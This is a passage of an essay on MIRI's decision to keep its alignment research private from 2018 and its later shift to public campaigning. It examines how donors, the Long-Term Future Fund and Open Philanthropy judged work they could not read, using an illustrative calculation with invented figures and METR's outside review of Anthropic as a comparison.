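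The comparison is weak evidence for openness because the projects differed in aim and difficulty. MIRI had published most of the Agent Foundations work that people admired, and other researchers can only build on ideas they have read. A private programme will therefore always look worse when judged by how much others build on it, even if its ideas are just as good.

### From private research to public campaigning

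MIRI (2024) says it scaled back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and began turning to public awareness and governance in 2023. MIRI wrote in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that broad public communication and policy change were now its top priority, though it would still support some technical research. It had concluded that alignment research, "both at MIRI and in the larger field", had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster.

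Most of the larger field published its work, so if MIRI's judgement of the field was right, openness had not produced enough progress either. This weakens the suggestion that publishing would have saved MIRI's private programme. The comparison is rough, because MIRI also thought poorly of most of the approaches that other groups were pursuing.

The new strategy reversed one of the four reasons for privacy. In 2018 Soares had insisted that MIRI's research was not a form of outreach. As late as 2021, a commenter under his reply to Taylor defended MIRI against the charge of being an advocacy group by pointing out that it had said basically nothing for four years. By the end of 2025, MIRI had about seven people working full-time on communications, a separate governance team, and only a small amount of in-house technical alignment research. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), published in June, described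 six new governance papers, MIRI's case for a global halt to frontier AI development, and a service that posts AI news and commentary seven days a week. Soares, now MIRI's president, is one of its main public speakers. According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, he thinks there is more than a 50% chance that humanity has less than ten years left.

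With hindsight, staying quiet for years hurt MIRI more than Soares allowed for, because it later needed the audience and allies it had chosen not to cultivate. It is less clear that he should have foreseen this. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI partly attributed its change in strategy to the events of 2023, when the public and policymakers took the danger of extinction more seriously than it had expected.

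MIRI did not announce in any of these updates that it had released the technical content of the new directions. When Soares gave up on the main project in 2020, he still had some hope for the theory behind it, but could not rule out that the theory was wrong.

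## Deciding whether to fund research that cannot be read

Donors who gave to MIRI after November 2018 were funding work that it mostly did not intend to show them. The strategy post came out four days before MIRI opened its yearly fundraiser. In it, Soares admitted that donors would find it harder to know whether the research deserved their support, but he suggested no method for judging it.

### What MIRI offered donors

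The appeal described MIRI's finances in detail. MIRI expected to spend $4.8 million in 2019, up from $3.5 million in 2018 and $2.1 million in 2017, and had reserves for about a year and a half. It had already raised about $4.3 million in 2018. Its main target of $500,000 would cover the rest of the 2019 budget, and a higher target of $1.2 million would let it grow faster. The fundraiser closed at $946,981 from 345 donors. In *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review*, MIRI revised the total to $951,817 from 348 donors and reported that about 37 per cent of it came from matching schemes.

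MIRI also told donors how it had used an unexpected surplus from the year before. It had run eight workshops introducing computer scientists to the risks of AI, which produced one full-time hire and about ten promising candidates. It had also expanded its internships, raised some salaries, and hired two of the ten researchers it wanted by the end of 2019. A donor could judge from this whether MIRI managed its money sensibly and could attract able people, but not whether those people were making progress.

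The appeal listed recent public results from Agent Foundations as evidence of research, including a classification of the ways a measure stops being useful once people start optimising for it, and a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player must give up some of its payoff to predict the other. MIRI called these results "relatively small" compared with two papers it planned to release. They also came from the programme that was hiring more slowly, so they were a poor guide to what most new money would fund. The promised papers were more useful to a donor, who could check later whether they had appeared. One of them, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, came out in 2019.

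The 2019 appeal followed the same pattern. MIRI asked for $1 million towards a 2020 budget of about $6.8 million, after spending around $6 million in 2019. It described some of its researchers' public work "without any intended implication that this is representative of the whole". MIRI was candid in saying so, but it was also telling donors not to judge the private research by the public work. It added that this kind of research often goes years between sizeable results, as much theoretical work does, so donors could not treat a year without results as a bad sign.

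### What silence reveals

A donor can normally learn something when a research group publishes nothing. Suppose a donor is 30 per cent confident that a group is productive. The group normally publishes, with a 20 per cent chance of releasing nothing in a given year if it is productive and a 70 per cent chance if it is not. After a year without publications, the donor should be only about 11 per cent confident, since (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.11.

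Now suppose the group has a policy of keeping nearly everything private, so the chance that it publishes nothing in a year is 95 per cent if it is productive and 98 per cent if it is not. The same calculation leaves the donor about 29 per cent confident that the group is productive, almost the same as before. All these figures are invented.

| Group's practice | Chance of a silent year if productive | Chance of a silent year if unproductive | Confidence after silence | Confidence after a publication |
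|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally publishes | 20% | 70% | 11% | 53% |
| Private by policy | 95% | 98% | 29% | 52% |

A supporter of MIRI could fairly use this result to argue that its silence was not evidence of failure. But the policy also makes good news rarer. A publication would raise the donor's confidence to just over half for either group, but the open group publishes in 45 per cent of years and the private group in about 3 per cent. The donor also loses the ability to notice a prolonged failure. If each year is independent, five consecutive silent years reduce confidence in the private group only to 27 per cent. MIRI's donors learned in December 2020 that its main private project had largely failed, and they learned it because MIRI chose to tell them.

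How much secrecy matters to a donor depends on what else they could fund. A donor who supports any group with at least a 25 per cent chance of being productive will keep funding the private group in years when published results would have persuaded them to stop. A donor who requires at least a 40 per cent chance will almost never fund it, even when it is doing excellent work that published results would have shown.

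The calculation also leaves out what a donor might infer from the policy itself, since a group with little to show gains more from secrecy. If productive groups were half as likely as unproductive ones to adopt such a policy, learning that a group had adopted it would lower the donor's confidence in the group from 30 to about 18 per cent. That drop is probably too large for MIRI, whose leaders had worried about dangerous ideas for years. Still, a donor who had never heard of MIRI would have had good reason to be slightly less confident in it.

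### Judging the people instead of the work

One long-standing donor to MIRI, who published a yearly comparison of AI safety organisations for other donors, had to decide within weeks of the announcement whether to fund it again. The donor thought secrecy might be necessary in a field with so many dangerous ideas, and that refusing to fund secret work would reward researchers for revealing things they should not. But paying anyone who claims to have important secrets invites charlatans, and a group that publishes nothing may have produced nothing worth publishing, may enjoy believing that it has exciting secrets, or may be hiding something bad.

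The donor considered relying on MIRI's character and decided that this would require impeccably honest people whose moral code outsiders understood and trusted. MIRI did not meet that standard, and neither did many of the other organisations in the comparison. Employees might also leak news of any wrongdoing without leaking the dangerous research. That might expose a fraud, but nobody would have a reason to leak news of an honest failure.

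The donor gave MIRI nothing that year, after many years of supporting work they considered groundbreaking and hard to replace. They wrote that they could not donate in good faith given the lack of disclosure, and noted that MIRI already had large reserves and a bigger budget than almost any other organisation in the comparison. They gave instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group in Berkeley whose published work had impressed them, and to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. They also planned to start paying individual researchers for useful research already done, which hardly works if the donor cannot see the research.

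This was a reasonable decision for a small donor, since MIRI did not urgently need the money and other groups were doing good work in public. The donor had once been a summer fellow at MIRI's predecessor, had friends on the staff, and thanked MIRI for spending a lot of time explaining itself. If all that did not give the donor a confident view, a stranger relying on the fundraising page had little chance of reaching one.

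Oliver Habryka reached a more favourable conclusion a few months later. He helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, which distributes pooled donations to people working on humanity's long-term prospects. In the fund's *April 2019* (2019), he explained why it had given MIRI $50,000 out of a round of $875,150. He had been surprised that logical induction was possible at all, and took it as some evidence that MIRI's methods could make progress. He considered it a strong sign of integrity that MIRI's core staff had worked on alignment when it brought them neither money nor status. He also thought the staff exceptionally competent, and gave weight to the support they had from other funders and advisers.

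Habryka did not mention the nondisclosure policy, but his argument from integrity also applies to it. He reasoned that people who had resisted bad incentives for so long would often be right to do something strange even when he could not see why. A donor who accepts this has some reason to accept the secrecy too. However, while integrity makes dishonesty unlikely, it does much less to rule out failure. A group's track record also gets older every year that it publishes little. Habryka's main example of technical progress dated from 2016, before MIRI began the programme it was now keeping private.

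His trust in other funders is also a problem, because if each funder is reassured by the others, several endorsements may rest on one person's judgement, or on no one's. A donor should therefore ask what each funder saw before counting their support as separate evidence.

Habryka kept the grant small because MIRI was already well funded, though he was unsure about this reasoning. He suspected that a few organisations do far more good than the rest, and that their advantages, such as their staff and choice of problem, change little as they grow. If so, the best group may deserve more money even when it already has plenty.

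In the same round, Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, the doctoral student who had worried about duplicating MIRI's hidden insights. Turner's work was public, and Habryka doubted that this kind of research would do much for the core problems of alignment. He supported the grant largely because researchers he trusted were excited about it. A funder who relies on experts to judge even public work loses less when a group stops publishing, as long as those experts can still read the research.

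### Asking someone else to read it

The donor who stopped giving had suggested that large donors could become insiders, read the private research, and tell everyone else whether it was worth supporting. The donor knew of no such arrangement at MIRI.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that became one of MIRI's largest funders, commissioned an unusually thorough review of five recent MIRI results, all from Agent Foundations. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part, and one programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who each wrote a review for Open Philanthropy.

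After reading MIRI's research, Open Philanthropy found most of it "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", and compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It therefore gave $500,000 instead of a larger grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave even that much mainly for other reasons, including MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem and Open Philanthropy's uncertainty about its own assessment.

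The review also shows how hard it is to judge MIRI's work even with full access. MIRI predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had time for much more discussion. The prediction came true, but it would have done so either way, so it does not help a donor decide who was right. Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. He had thought about such questions the longest, but he had also worked with MIRI, which was one reason Open Philanthropy asked for newer papers. The people best able to understand a small and unusual research programme will often have personal ties to it.

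Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI despite its doubts of 2016. In October 2017 it recommended $3.75 million over three years. In February 2019, three months after MIRI announced its policy, Open Philanthropy added a two-year grant, which MIRI (2019) put at $2,112,500. A top-up in November 2019 raised the amount to $2,652,500. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended another $7,703,750.

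A committee of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers set the size of both later grants. According to *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, the members reviewed material submitted by several organisations, met to discuss it, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget among them. They could also vote to save some of the money, and Open Philanthropy averaged the votes. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, Open Philanthropy added that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in the past, but that the committee's combined judgement had determined the amount.

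Averaging makes it less likely that one person's enthusiasm or dislike decides a grant, and a fixed budget makes the members compare MIRI with its rivals. But an average does not show the members' reasons. When Open Philanthropy announced these two grants, it did not discuss the nondisclosure policy or say whether any committee member had read private research. A small donor could infer that several well-informed people thought MIRI deserved a good deal of money, but could not tell whether the committee had evaluated the secret work or had relied, like Habryka, on the people doing it.

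These grants are also the best evidence of how secrecy affected MIRI's funding. According to MIRI, Open Philanthropy's yearly support rose from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.31 million in 2019, even before the top-up. Another funder, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, gave $600,000. Together these sums would cover about 60 per cent of what MIRI expected to spend in 2019. MIRI might have received still more if it had published its research, but the policy did not drive away its largest funders. Secrecy was probably harder on small donors, who had no staff to investigate and no committee to brief them.

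### A working example, and its limits

An outsider can vouch for evidence that the public cannot see, as METR did in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. After reading the private version of an Anthropic risk report, METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models might already have crossed a warning threshold.

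MIRI could have adopted similar terms in 2018 by letting two or three outsiders read the research under a promise of confidentiality, while leaving them free to publish an unfavourable verdict. That freedom matters most, because donors learn little from a reviewer who can only praise the work or stay silent.

Finding such reviewers would have been harder for MIRI. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need both expertise and independence, and the 2016 review suggests that few people had both when it came to evaluating MIRI. METR could also examine measurements of AI systems, whereas MIRI's researchers mostly reported feeling less confused. Even so, METR found that much of Anthropic's redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

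Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, objects more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of judging whether humans might lose control of AI is too young for outsiders simply to verify companies' claims. She adds that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment". Deconfusion has the same problem, because MIRI never published a standard for judging its progress. A reviewer could still have told donors whether substantial work existed, whether the reasons for hiding it were plausible, and whether the staff described it honestly. That would have ruled out the worst explanations for the silence, even if the reviewer could not tell whether the research would succeed.

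### The donors MIRI wants

By late 2025 MIRI had a different answer to donors who wanted more information. A commenter asked it for a concrete list of its outputs and budgets over several years. For projects too dangerous to describe, the commenter suggested giving at least the hours spent, the general type of project, whether it was still running, and any effects it had had.

A MIRI employee replied that MIRI had closed its research years earlier for fear of speeding up AI, but had a different reason for not publishing a full list of its outputs. It wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without having to justify every one. It was therefore seeking only donors willing to pay for a range of experiments, most of which might fail. The employee wrote that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should send MIRI less money, and that MIRI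 did not feel entitled to anyone's support.

This is a fair description of the bargain, and many good research funders accept something like it. By then donors could also judge more of MIRI's work, including a book and its governance research. But in the answer, the need to hide dangerous ideas is separate from the wish not to account for each project, and the two were easy to confuse in 2018. The commenter's suggestions would have made MIRI more accountable at almost no risk, because an AI developer can't build on a count of hours or a note that a project has ended. Donors to any secretive research group can reasonably ask for this kind of information, and they should be more suspicious of a refusal to give it than of the secrecy itself.
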